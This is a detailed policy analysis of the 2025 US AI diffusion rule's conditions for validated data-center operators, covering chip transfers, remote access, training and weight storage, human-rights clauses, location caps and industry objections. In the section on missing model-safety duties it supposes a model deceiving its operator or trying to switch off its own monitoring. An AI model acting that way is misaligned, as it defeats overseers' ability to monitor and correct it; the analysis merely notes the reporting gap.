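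Even on the narrower reading, paragraph 2 had no minimum. One of a US company's thousands of researchers might write a paper with a scientist at a Chinese military university. BIS did not say whether that would count as a "joint activity", or whether the company could fix the problem by ending the collaboration.

### Investments, suppliers and Chinese stakes

#### Investments in China

Since January 2025, the US Treasury Department has prohibited some investments by US persons in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and required notice of others. Paragraph 3 required VEUs and their parents, subsidiaries and personnel to follow these rules as if they were US persons. Foreign companies had to send their notices to BIS instead of the Treasury. BIS also disallowed an exception that the Treasury could grant for investments that another country's controls adequately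 covered.

This could have restricted investments far beyond the data center. For example, a sovereign wealth fund that owned the Abu Dhabi company could not have bought a stake in a Beijing start-up if the Treasury rules would have barred a US investor from doing so. This would have applied even if the fund had hundreds of billions of dollars in other investments and no part in running the servers.

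The security case for this requirement is that foreign money and expertise can help China build the technology that US controls are meant to deny it. It would also be odd to give scarce chips to a company whose parent was financing a Chinese competitor. But such an investment does not move chips or computing power to China, so the requirement did much more to align foreign investors with US policy than to prevent diversion.

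#### Chinese equipment

A VEU also had to show that it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on advanced AI chips and certain networking and encryption equipment from companies with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This was narrower than the ban on all Chinese equipment in the 2024 application. BIS added two other US lists:

- *The Federal Communications Commission's list of risky communications equipment and services.* It includes Huawei and ZTE equipment, some Hikvision and Dahua surveillance cameras, and services from China Telecom and China Mobile. An operator might have had to replace the cameras that its guards used.
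- *Commerce Department decisions on information technology from foreign adversaries.* In 2024, the department used this program to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in the United States.

The case for restricting networking equipment is strong, because a manufacturer that supplies updates for a switch may be able to see or redirect its traffic. The case for restricting Chinese AI chips is weaker. Having Huawei chips in a data center does not help anyone steal the Nvidia chips there, although Huawei's engineers might need to visit the building to maintain their chips. The requirement would also have deprived Huawei of customers, which may have been part of its purpose.

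BIS did not define "dependency". A data-center company with one old Huawei router probably did not have a dependency, but one that belonged to a national telephone operator and used that operator's Huawei-built network to reach customers might well have had one.

#### Reporting partners and shareholders

VEUs had to report all joint ventures and other "cooperative activities," regardless of size, with companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or with anyone on the Entity List or the main US sanctions list. They also had to report their debts to such companies or listed parties, and any stakes these held in the VEU.

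Stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, "whichever is lower", were exempt. The lower figure is $1 million for any company worth more than $100 million, which would have included nearly any business buying tens of thousands of AI chips. For a company worth $50 billion, $1 million is 0.002 percent of the shares.

Investors acting together had to add up their stakes, as did agencies of the same government. If three Chinese state funds each held $400,000 of a company's shares, the company would have had to report all three. The rule would have stopped a government from hiding a larger stake by splitting it among its agencies, but a combined stake of $1.2 million gives no meaningful influence over a company worth billions.

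A large public company might not know about such a stake, because brokers and custodians often hold shares on behalf of the real owners. US securities law generally requires investors to disclose a holding only if it exceeds 5 percent of a company's voting shares. A US cloud company would therefore have had to look for Chinese shareholders with stakes thousands of times smaller than those it normally hears about.

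The exemption covered only companies whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in a listed allied country. If the Abu Dhabi company was private or traded on its local exchange, it would have had to report even a single share held by a Chinese company.

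## Limits on customers, uses, training and location

An operator with vetted staff and no Chinese shareholders could still rent its chips to a Chinese customer over the internet. Ordinary export rules mostly allowed this, because BIS had long treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export of the chip. BIS therefore restricted remote access through its data-center program, which required operators to agree to limits on customers and uses to receive chips.

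### Computing power as a service

In October 2008, a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the EAR applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that a provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer, so the service is not subject to the EAR. The provider is also not the exporter of whatever the customer computes and does not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

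DeButts (2014) counts three opinions on cloud services from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) up to 2014. The third, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), extended the reasoning to software. A foreign user who runs a program on a US server sends in data and gets results back but never receives a copy of the program, so no software is exported. BIS applied this even to users who worked for foreign governments.

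The reasoning works badly for AI training, though it was sensible for most cloud services of the time. A Chinese developer that rents 10,000 chips for three months can leave with a trained model and may not need the chips again. In October 2023, BIS said it was worried that China might get around the chip controls by renting computing power, but it was still considering how to respond, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*.

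The 2009 opinion left some restrictions in place. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, a US person needed a license to provide any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that the service would do so. But the company that requested the opinion had told BIS that cloud providers could not see what their customers were running, so many providers would never have had that knowledge.

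BIS also said that conditions attached to an exported computer could still apply when it was used to provide a cloud service, even though the service itself was not subject to the EAR. For example, License Exception APP barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using computers shipped under it, in person or remotely. That restriction still applied if a cloud company had received the computer under APP or under a license with similar terms. The VEU conditions on remote access rest on the same legal idea, that BIS did not need to regulate the service if it could make the computer's owner accept limits in return for the hardware.

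In the same answer, however, BIS exempted clouds that spread work across many machines, if nobody could tell which machine a user was on. A VEU would have had a weaker case for this exemption, because the 2025 conditions applied to the company's conduct as well as to particular machines. An operator that fills a hall with controlled chips also knows that customers using that hall are using those chips.

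The main weakness of this approach is that it binds only companies that accept the conditions. A Malaysian operator that had bought its chips without needing a license had not accepted them, and could keep renting those chips to Chinese customers. BIS did not issue a general control on remote access until November 2026.

### Which customers an operator could serve

Two of the sample conditions that BIS published in the Federal Register in 2024 concerned customers. One banned access for people working for entities or countries of concern, and the other set a threshold on the computing power supplied to them. The ban seems to make the threshold unnecessary, since a customer with no access cannot use any computing power. BIS probably meant the conditions as alternatives, or meant the ban to cover mainly people who entered the building or administered the machines.

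BIS did not publish the thresholds or define "entities of concern", so it is impossible to say how much computing power an ordinary Chinese company could have rented. But a limit on computing power has a practical advantage, because the operator can measure how many chips each account uses and for how long, even if it knows nothing about the customer's work.

#### Transfers of chips

Paragraph 4 of the 2025 guidelines barred a VEU from transferring advanced chips, without permission from BIS, to:

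- entities located or headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country;
- people working for anyone on the Entity List, the main US sanctions list or the State Department's nonproliferation sanctions lists;
- people employed by the government of Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or who presented a high risk of facilitating diversion there.

The last of these gave BIS some protection against front companies. A newly registered trading company in Dubai, with no offices and a large order for servers, might have no provable connection to China but still present a high risk. BIS did not say how an operator should judge that risk.

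Paragraph 4 covered "chips, assemblies, or computers" and did not mention access to them. Given BIS's opinions, an operator could reasonably have concluded that ordinary cloud rental was not a transfer. The answer is less clear if a Chinese customer leased a locked cage of servers for three years and ran them with its own staff. That customer would have had something close to possession, and a cautious operator would have asked BIS first.

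#### Training and inference

BIS dealt with remote access mainly in paragraph 7, which distinguished *training*, in which a developer creates or changes a model's weights, from *inference*, in which someone runs a finished model. Without BIS's permission, a VEU could not train a model with covered model weights outside the listed allied countries, or rent out computing power to train one for a company headquartered outside them. Covered model weights were roughly those of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

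The restriction on customers extended beyond China. A US cloud company with universal VEU status would have needed permission to rent chips to a company based in Poland, Israel or India for training a covered model. This applied even to chips in Virginia, because paragraph 7 covered the VEU's whole corporate family.

Inference remained open to all these customers. Paragraph 7 expressly did not prohibit access to AI models through an API, or the rental of computing power for inference. It would prohibit them only if the government imposed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in the preamble that it wanted people around the world to be able to use even the most advanced models through applications and APIs. A ban that applied only abroad would also have achieved little, since customers could have switched to data centers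 in the United States.

#### What a Chinese company could still have rented

Suppose a Chinese AI developer that was not on any US list approached the Abu Dhabi company, a national VEU.

| Request | Answer under the 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|
| Buy some of the chips | Only with BIS's permission (paragraph 4) |
| Use a model running in the data center through an API | Yes |
| Rent chips to run its own model | Yes, unless the weights were covered (paragraph 8) |
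| Rent chips to train a model with fewer than 10^26 operations | Yes |
| Rent chips to train a covered model | Only with BIS's permission (paragraph 7) |

All of this was subject to paragraph 9's restrictions on military and other harmful uses. A company on the Entity List would have been a much riskier customer. Paragraph 9 barred support for "activities described in part 744", the part of the EAR that contains the Entity List, but the list mainly restricts shipments of goods, software and technology to listed companies. BIS did not say whether paragraph 9 also barred selling them computing time.

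The exception for training below the threshold was large. An H100 achieves perhaps 40 percent of its rated speed in a large training run. At that rate, 10,000 H100s complete about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, less than a third of the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model a few weeks before the diffusion rule, and its published figures imply that the final training run took about 3 × 10^24 operations. The Abu Dhabi company could have rented out enough chips to train such a model in about ten days without breaking paragraph 7.

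Several features of the paragraph would have made it difficult to enforce even above the threshold:

- *Split training.* The ban covered training "in whole or in part". But if the Chinese developer trained for 90 days at each of four data centers in turn, using 10,000 H100s each time, it could pass 10^26 operations while each operator saw only 3 × 10^25.
- *Disguised training.* A long job on thousands of closely connected chips usually looks different from inference. But reinforcement learning, a common method of improving finished models, consists largely of generating answers and scoring them, so much of it resembles inference.
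- *Subsidiaries.* Paragraph 7 referred to where the customer was headquartered and did not mention its parent company. A Chinese developer's German subsidiary could have argued that its headquarters were in Germany.

BIS probably left out parent companies by mistake, since it included them elsewhere in the same rule. Companies that received chips under the exception for listed allied countries had to certify that they would not rent out the chips to train covered models for anyone whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside those countries.

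BIS also added "red flag 28" to its guidance for exporters, a warning for cloud companies whether or not they were VEUs. If a company helped train a covered model for a customer with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside the listed allied countries, it was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the company had to apply for a license or tell the customer to do so. A red flag calls for an inquiry and does not itself prohibit the sale. National Law Review describes this one as effectively restricting cloud services to China, which is a fair description of its likely effect on cautious companies.

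### What counted as a covered model

To decide which models were dangerous enough to control, BIS used training computation as a proxy for capability. It cited research showing that, for a fixed model design, performance generally improves with more computation. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. Government experts expected models above that level to make weapons development and other threats significantly easier.

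The definition in entry 4E091 had several parts, as the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in the preamble:

- *Parameters.* The entry covered any value that a model learned in training.
- *Operations.* The count included later training such as fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and preparing data.
- *Publication.* Published weights were exempt. So were the weights of a published model that someone had trained further, within limits. The additional training could use up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25 percent of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.
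- *A rising threshold.* The entry did not cover a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks.
- *Foreign models.* Weights produced abroad on controlled chips came under US jurisdiction too.

The threshold would rise as open models improved, so the controls would stop covering weaker closed models. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer be covered. A thief would have little reason to steal it, since a better model was free to download. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it.

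*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic. Because published weights were exempt, a US developer needed a license, or a facility that met strict security requirements, to keep a closed copy of its model in Abu Dhabi, but could post the same weights on a public website without a license. The 2025 guidelines repeated that they did not prevent intentional publication.

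BIS made this choice because it judged that the benefits of open models to small companies and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being, and because it knew of no open model above the threshold. The control also had a narrower purpose than *The Open Weight Paradox* implies. It was meant to keep closed weights from being stolen or sent abroad, and that protection was still useful for models a developer chose to keep secret, even though the developer was free to publish them.

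#### More efficient training

A threshold based on operations also weakens as training becomes more efficient. BIS noted in the preamble that private advances in algorithms had let developers of closed models get more capability from the same computing power. If such advances halved the operations needed for the same performance, a model that once took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train would take 8 × 10^25.

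Entry 4E091 would not have covered the weights of the more efficient model. An operator could have stored them in the Abu Dhabi data center without following the limits on storage in paragraph 8 or on data flow in paragraph 15. A foreign company that knew how to train a similar model could have done so on chips rented from a VEU.

The rising threshold could not correct for this because it moved only upward. BIS also defined it by the number of operations used in training, although the preamble described it as an exemption for "less powerful" models. A closed model could therefore be more capable than every published model and still escape control if its developer had trained it efficiently.

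BIS wrote that it would consider better measures of a model's capabilities if any became available. The caps on chips did not depend on the threshold, so they would still have applied however efficiently developers trained their models.

### Where operators could train and store models

#### Training

Paragraph 7's ban on training mattered because the chip caps alone would not have prevented such training. BIS set the caps for national VEUs to keep their clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. But at the rate assumed above, the 40,000 H100s allowed in the first quarter of 2025 could have completed 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. With the 1,700 H100s that a company could receive in a year without a license, the same computation would have taken more than four years.

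The Abu Dhabi company could therefore have owned enough chips to train a covered model but been forbidden to train one, for itself or anyone else. It could have trained smaller models freely. A US company with a universal VEU data center nearby would have faced the same restriction there, but could have trained covered models in the United States or another listed country.

#### Fine-tuning

Paragraph 7 allowed a VEU to fine-tune a covered model if the fine-tuning took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the limit was 2.5 × 10^25, or about ten weeks on 10,000 H100s. That is far more than most businesses need to adapt a model to their language or industry, and several times the computation DeepSeek reported for all of V3's training.

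BIS did not say whether repeated rounds of fine-tuning counted together. If each round counted separately, an operator could have done four rounds, each using 25 percent of the original training computation, and used as much in total as the original developer. The paragraph also did not exclude Chinese customers from fine-tuning, though sending them the resulting weights would generally have required a license subject to a presumption of denial.

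#### Storage

Paragraph 8 allowed a VEU to store covered weights in a listed allied country. The VEU could also store them elsewhere, except in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, if a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed allied country owned or operated the facility. Such a facility had to meet the cybersecurity and staff requirements in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18.

This excluded the Abu Dhabi company's own data center, however good its security was. A US cloud company could have stored the same weights in an equally secure building next door. The Abu Dhabi company could have qualified by hiring a US company to operate its facility, since the paragraph required allied ownership or operation, not both. A US operator would have been easier for US courts to reach and probably less willing to hand over weights to the local government, although the building's owner would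 still have been subject to that government.

The storage limit also restricted inference, because a data center needs a copy of a model's weights to run it. The Abu Dhabi company could have offered inference on published or smaller models but not on covered ones. Its customers could still have used a covered model over the internet from a data center in Germany, with somewhat slower responses and less control over where their data went.

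### Human rights and democracy

BIS also set conditions on what people did with the computing power, whoever they were. Under paragraph 1, an applicant needed a credible plan for respecting human rights or a record of having done so. Under paragraph 9, a VEU had to ensure that nobody used items subject to the EAR to support:

- activities described in part 744, such as work on weapons of mass destruction;
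- military and intelligence entities located or headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country;
- other military and intelligence entities that BIS told the VEU could threaten US security, or could enable human rights abuses or the repression of democracy;
- activities that enable human rights abuses or the repression of democracy, including censorship, "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance" and abusive collection and analysis of genetic data.

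The White House said countries of concern were already using AI, including US-made AI, for abuses such as mass surveillance. The first two items extended familiar export restrictions to the use of the data center, and the third let BIS name specific organizations. The fourth was much broader because it applied to any user, including an allied government, and depended on what the user did.

Suppose Abu Dhabi's police asked the company to run face recognition on footage from thousands of street cameras. Even if the request were legal under local law, the company would have to decide whether the surveillance was "arbitrary", a term that also appears in the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. BIS did not cite the treaty or any other standard. The police could use face recognition to find a kidnapped child or to identify peaceful protesters, and the company might see only a stream of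 images in either case.

"Censorship" and "repression of democracy" were even harder to apply. BIS was offering national VEU status to companies in monarchies and one-party states, some of which have laws requiring internet companies to block political content. Read literally, paragraph 9 would have barred a VEU from hosting a search engine that obeyed those laws. BIS may have intended that result in serious cases, but it probably did not mean to exclude nearly every local internet business there.

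#### How BIS could have enforced the clauses

Under paragraph 1, BIS could have refused an applicant with a poor record. That would have been easiest when there was public evidence, for example that the company had sold spyware to a government that used it against journalists. A new company with no record needed only a "credible plan", and BIS did not say what it should contain.

After approval, the VEU would have had to monitor its own compliance under paragraph 11. It could have screened customers, prohibited abuses by contract and closed violators' accounts. It could not easily have inspected customers' data, because many customers would have encrypted it, and inspection might have invaded the privacy of the people the data described.

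BIS would probably have relied heavily on outside information, such as reports from journalists, human rights groups and US embassies. It could then have requested the company's records and, under paragraph 19, revoked its VEU status or denied it chips. No independent assessor had to check compliance with paragraph 9.

The clause on named military and intelligence entities would have been the easiest to enforce, because if BIS told the Abu Dhabi company to stop serving a particular intelligence agency, both would have known what the condition required. BIS already used a similar method in its Entity List, where it added Chinese surveillance companies in 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang. It could have limited the broader clause similarly, by requiring action only after it had named a user or a practice.

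A company could also have faced conflicting demands from two governments. It might have lost its business license if it refused a demand from its own interior ministry, or its supply of chips if it complied. A company that had already installed all the chips it needed might have chosen to obey the ministry.

### How much computing power could go abroad

Paragraph 6 limited where a universal VEU could place its chips. A US cloud company with one billion TPP would have the equivalent of about 63,200 H100s.

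| Location | Maximum share | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 50% | 500,000,000 | 31,600 |
| Outside the listed allied countries | 25% | 250,000,000 | 15,800 |
| Any one country outside the listed allied countries | 7% | 70,000,000 | 4,400 |

If the company placed 250 million TPP outside the allied countries, it could place only another 250 million in allied countries other than the United States. It would also have had to spread its full 25 percent across at least four countries, because three at 7 percent each come to 21 percent. A Japanese company of the same size faced the second and third limits but not the first, so it could have kept all its chips outside the United States.

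New chips raised the total as well as the amount abroad. Suppose the company had all its chips in the United States and wanted to add *n* TPP of new ones in India. The 7 percent limit then required

*n* ≤ 0.07 × (1,000,000,000 + *n*),

which gives a maximum of about 75.3 million TPP, or 4,760 H100s. That is slightly more than the 4,400 it could have moved there from its existing stock.

The company's total could also shrink. If it had 70 million of its 1 billion TPP in India and then sold chips located in Texas with 100 million TPP, India's share would rise from 7 percent to 7.8 percent without any new shipment there. BIS did not explain whether this was a violation. Paragraph 6 barred the company from "transferring or installing" too much abroad, so it had arguably done nothing wrong until it added more chips. BIS said it would measure the 50 percent limit on the dates of the twice-yearly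 chip reports, but set no measurement dates for the other two limits.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) estimates that 7 percent would likely amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. A company would have needed more than 1.4 million H100s in total for 7 percent to equal even 100,000, so the estimate fits only the very largest cloud companies.

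The percentage limits were much tighter than the national VEU caps for a smaller company. In the second quarter of 2025, when companies would have had to begin complying, a national VEU could have had 949.5 million TPP in a single country, while the US company in the example could have had only 70 million. Its 7 percent limit would have matched the national cap only if it owned about 13.6 billion TPP, or 857,000 H100s.

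A US company of moderate size that wanted one large data center in India would therefore have done better to apply for national status, even though this required a separate approval and possibly extra conditions. It could also have worked with an Indian company that owned the chips, because paragraph 6 counted only chips that the universal VEU's corporate family owned. The Indian company would then have needed its own VEU status, and its purchases would have counted toward its own cap.

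## How far the requirements went beyond preventing diversion

Under paragraph 6, a US cloud company with 100,000 H100s could have put up to 7,000 of them in Poland, while one with 50,000 could have put only 3,500 there. These limits would have applied even if both companies used the same building and guards and had the same kinds of customers. The smaller company's chips would then have been no more likely to end up in China, so the limit must have had some purpose besides preventing diversion.

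One way to tell whether a condition had a purpose beyond preventing diversion is to ask whether the US government would still have had a reason to impose it if no chip or computing power could ever reach a barred party. The reason has to be the government's own, because nearly every security measure is useful to a building's owner. A company locks its doors to protect its property, but that does not explain why the United States would make the locks a condition of an export approval.

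### The 19 paragraphs

The table applies this test to the main requirement in each paragraph of the BIS guidelines. A question mark means the classification is doubtful, usually because BIS combined different kinds of requirement in one paragraph.

| Paragraph | Class | Still a reason without diversion? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan or track record | Operating (?) | Partly | Mostly about running a secure facility, but also covers export compliance and human rights |
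| 2. Military and intelligence ties | Diversion (?) | Partly | A partner of the Chinese army could pass it computing power, but could also share research |
| 3. Investments, suppliers and Chinese stakes | Operating (?) | Yes | The investment rules concern money, though reports of Chinese stakes might reveal a route for diversion |
| 4. Transfers of chips | Diversion | No | Bans sales to barred parties |
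| 5. Notice of transfers and new countries | Diversion | No | Gives officials time to object before chips move somewhere riskier |
| 6. Location shares | Diversion (?) | Yes | Controls where chips go, but according to the company's size |
| 7. Training | Conduct (?) | Yes | Limits what the VEU itself may train, but also which customers can rent chips for the largest models |
| 8. Storage of weights | Operating (?) | Yes | Protects weights from thieves and host governments |
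| 9. Prohibited uses | Conduct | Partly | The bans on barred military users overlap with diversion, but most of the human-rights clause does not |
| 10. Chip counts | Diversion | No | Helps show whether chips are missing, though BIS also needed the counts to measure location shares |
| 11. Monitoring and records | Diversion (?) | Partly | Includes checks on end users, but supports every other condition too |
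| 12. Certification and government arrangements | Diversion (?) | Partly | A host government can help or hinder diversion, but BIS did not say what an arrangement had to contain |
| 13. Ownership | Diversion (?) | Partly | A Chinese owner could direct computing power to China, or order staff to hand over weights |
| 14. Baseline security | Operating | Yes | Protects data and weights as well as chips |
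| 15. AI-specific cybersecurity | Operating | Yes | Mainly protects weights, though usage logs could reveal barred customers |
| 16. Transit | Diversion | No | Tracks chips until they arrive |
| 17. Disposal | Diversion | No | Keeps old chips from going back into use with a barred party |
| 18. Staff vetting | Operating | Yes | An employee could steal weights without moving a chip |
| 19. Penalties | Diversion (?) | Partly | Applied to every condition, but cutting off a dishonest operator also limits how many chips it can divert |

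Eleven paragraphs are in the diversion class, six in the operating class and two in the conduct class. Only five would have lost their main purpose if diversion had been impossible.

These counts understate how much of the guidelines concerned operations, because the paragraphs differ greatly in size. Paragraph 14 alone incorporated 418 cybersecurity controls, while paragraph 4 is a short list of people barred from having the chips. An honest company would have spent most of its compliance budget on operating conditions.

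### Stolen weights and stolen computing power

There is a good argument that most of the operating conditions were diversion controls in a wider sense, because the United States restricts chips for what people can do with them. A Chinese developer that wants a model trained with 10^26 operations could smuggle in 10,000 H100s, worth perhaps $300 million, and run them for about 290 days. It could instead pay a hacker to copy the weights of a finished model from a data center in Germany. It would then have its model without any hardware moving or anyone in China using a foreign chip. Renting the 10,000 chips for that long at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million, so the stolen weights would replace roughly that much computing.

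In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two purposes for its conditions, protecting stored copies of the most advanced models and reducing the risk of chip diversion. BIS had also put covered model weights on the control list, so sending them to China without a license would have been illegal whether or not any chips moved.

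The rule's structure also supports this reading. According to the text in AGORA, when BIS let companies from listed allied countries hold covered weights outside the VEU program, it required them to meet only paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, and left out those on transit, disposal and chip counts. BIS evidently saw 14, 15 and 18 as the paragraphs that protected weights.

Some of the same measures also help prevent diversion in the narrow sense. An intruder working for a barred party could use a stolen administrator's password to run jobs on the chips, giving that party computing power. Cybersecurity controls and vetting of administrators make this harder.

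The argument is weakest for local operators such as the Abu Dhabi company. Under paragraphs 7 and 8, it could neither train nor store covered weights in a data center it owned and ran, unless BIS permitted the training. Paragraph 14 still applied to it in full, including the same annual assessment that a US cloud company faced for a data center containing some of the world's most valuable models. A thief in Abu Dhabi could have targeted chips, computing time, customers' data and smaller models, which are all worth protecting. But an intruder would have struggled to hide a large training run from an operator that sells its chips by the hour.

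A lighter standard for data centers without covered weights would have been more consistent with BIS's decision that weights below the threshold were not dangerous enough to need an export license. BIS made this distinction in paragraph 15(c), where the limits on data flow applied only to covered weights. It could have defended a single standard as easier to administer, and argued that smaller models matter as well, especially as training becomes more efficient.

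Nor does the argument justify the controls in paragraph 14, such as emergency lighting, that only keep a data center running.

### Conditions on the recipient's business

Other conditions are much harder to describe as diversion controls, even in the wider sense. The clearest case is the rule that a US company with universal VEU status had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States. A company could have broken this rule by building too much in Canada or Japan, even though BIS trusted both countries enough to let their companies receive chips without individual licenses.

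The 7 percent limit had a better security rationale, because it restricted how many of a company's chips any one host government could seize. But a fixed number of chips would have done that more reliably, because 7 percent of a large company's chips is still a lot. For a company with two million H100s, it is 140,000 chips.

The government was fairly open about having an aim beyond preventing diversion. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. The law firm Jenner & Block likewise describes the requirement to keep 75 percent of computing power in allied countries as a way to extend US and allied dominance in AI infrastructure.

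The location shares went beyond preventing diversion, but not necessarily beyond the purposes of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorizes export controls. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security quoted the act's statement that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing.

Anthropic made the most detailed case for keeping data centers in the United States in its comment on the rule. It argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build enough data centers both in the United States and abroad in the near term. Foreign governments were offering large subsidies, so without controls companies would build the data centers in those countries, as solar panel and battery manufacturers had done with their factories. Within three to five years, the United States might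 depend on foreign data centers to run its AI models and perhaps to train them.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this outcome, since it buys a lot of computing power and said US developers were short of it. Its argument may still be right, but it would be just as strong if every data center abroad were perfectly secure, so it is about industrial strategy and national power. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* starts from a similar premise, that countries able to obtain the best models and deploy them widely could gain a significant strategic advantage.

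#### Training, investments and human rights

Paragraph 7 was partly a security measure, because a host government could seize a model while a company was training it. But paragraph 8 suggests that security was not the only reason. A US company could have stored a finished covered model in its own secure data center in Abu Dhabi, but could not have trained the same model there without permission from BIS. Training might need more protection than storage because it exposes secret techniques that a finished model does not, but BIS could have required that protection, just as it required security for storage. BIS seems to have also wanted to keep the capacity to train such models in allied countries.

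The investment rules in paragraph 3 had less to do with preventing diversion. The United States had reasons to discourage a foreign fund from buying shares in a Beijing start-up, but those reasons would have applied equally to a fund that owned no data centers.

The human-rights duties also went beyond preventing diversion, though they were less of a departure from existing policy. BIS had long used export controls to keep equipment from abusive police forces and surveillance companies. Paragraph 9 was new in making a data-center operator responsible for preventing abuse by all its customers, including its own government.

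VEU status was a privilege, and the United States was entitled to ask for something in return. Companies often accept unrelated conditions to obtain government contracts. But a large data-center company outside the allied countries could not easily have turned down VEU status, because ordinary licenses would have given it far fewer chips, so it might have accepted investment rules it would otherwise have refused.

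### No duty to test or report on AI models

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule partly by what advanced models might do. The preamble gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data, which could supply protocols and troubleshooting advice to people without the skills to make a weapon. But none of the 19 paragraphs required anyone to find out whether a model could do this.

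Three duties that often appear in proposals for regulating AI were missing:

- *Evaluating models for danger.* A VEU did not have to test a model for dangerous capabilities before training, hosting or releasing it. The nearest requirement came from the NSA information sheet that paragraph 15 made binding, which recommends testing how well a model resists attack. This means checking whether an outsider can compromise the model, which is different from checking whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent.
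- *Publishing a safety framework.* Such a document sets out which dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Paragraph 1 required a plan or track record on security, export compliance and human rights, but the plan did not have to cover dangerous models, and the VEU did not have to publish it.
- *Reporting model incidents.* VEUs had to report stolen or damaged chips and any failure to meet a condition. If a model helped a customer design a pathogen, the operator would probably have had to tell BIS, because paragraph 9 barred support for weapons work. If a model deceived its operator or tried to switch off its own monitoring, paragraph 11 would not have required a report unless the model also caused a breach of some other condition.

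The rules on fine-tuning show the same gap. Paragraph 7 limited only the amount of computation, but developers can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that limit. An operator could have done so without testing the resulting model. A VEU could also have published untested weights, because the guidelines did not apply to intentional publication.

BIS was mainly concerned with who held the models. It wrote in the preamble that the models could bring large benefits "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". The guidelines were meant to ensure that the holders were trustworthy and the conditions secure. They did not address the possibility that a model might be dangerous even when a trustworthy company held it securely.

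BIS had itself proposed the alternative in September 2024, in a separate rule under which US developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would report their safety test results to the government. That rule was based on an executive order that President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, a week after BIS announced the diffusion rule. The proposal would not have applied to the Abu Dhabi company in any case, because it covered only US persons and companies.

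There was a reasonable case for leaving such duties out. Many VEUs would only have rented out chips, and would have been badly placed to test their customers' models. A model's developer knows the model and can change it. The case is weaker for a VEU that trained its own models, which could have been quite capable while staying below the threshold.

Supporters of the rule did not necessarily see the omission as a problem. Anthropic reported in its comment that one of its recent models gave better advice than earlier ones on key steps toward a biological weapon, though it still made critical errors. The company recommended keeping such technology away from adversaries but did not ask BIS to make chip recipients test their models.

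### Objections to the tiers and caps

The public argument over the rule was mostly about which countries could buy chips and how many. Critics usually called the listed allied countries Tier 1, the arms-embargoed countries and Macau Tier 3, and everyone else Tier 2.

Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, attacked the rule the day it was announced. Fortune (2025) quotes Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle calling it "sweeping overreach" and a "200+ page regulatory morass". Nvidia's own statement said the federal government had wisely refrained from dictating how companies design, market and sell mainstream computers. Nvidia objected to controlling sales around the world at all, so better-designed security conditions would not have answered its objection.

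Microsoft would have bought the chips and was an obvious candidate for universal VEU status, but it also objected to the tiers. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* urged the new administration to pursue lighter regulation and promote American AI abroad. GeekWire reports that Microsoft president Brad Smith complained about "quantitative limits" on building data centers in Tier 2 countries, citing Switzerland, Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates, among others.

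The European Commission had a similar complaint. On the day of the announcement, Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern that the rule restricted sales to some EU countries, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Seventeen of the 27 member states were outside the allied list. A company in Warsaw would have faced limits on its chips that a competitor in Berlin would not, even though both operate in the EU's single market.

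#### The chip industry's comment

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for nearly all US chip revenue, filed a more technical comment. It made seven specific objections, which concerned country groups, caps, the way BIS counted computing power, and exceptions to the license requirement. Among its points were the following:

- *The tiers did not match existing country groups.* The association wanted BIS to use the groups already in the EAR, and wrote that more than 20 NATO allies were inexplicably in Tier 2. The correct figure was 19 of the 32 members, which is still a large share of the alliance.
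- *The caps ignored population.* India and Luxembourg had the same allowance for ordinary licensed imports. This came to about one H100 for every 14 people in Luxembourg and one for every 29,000 in India.
- *The caps encouraged hoarding.* Companies would apply early and for more chips than they needed, and one large cloud company could use up a whole country's allowance.
- *Chips could count more than once.* A chip may pass through several countries during manufacturing, and its computing power could count against the cap in each. In the association's example, chips with 0.9 million TPP counted as 2.7 million.
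- *The small-order exception would soon be outdated.* Some members had nearly quadrupled the TPP of their products in two years. If a new chip had four times the TPP of an H100, a buyer could import only about 425 a year under this exception, instead of 1,700.

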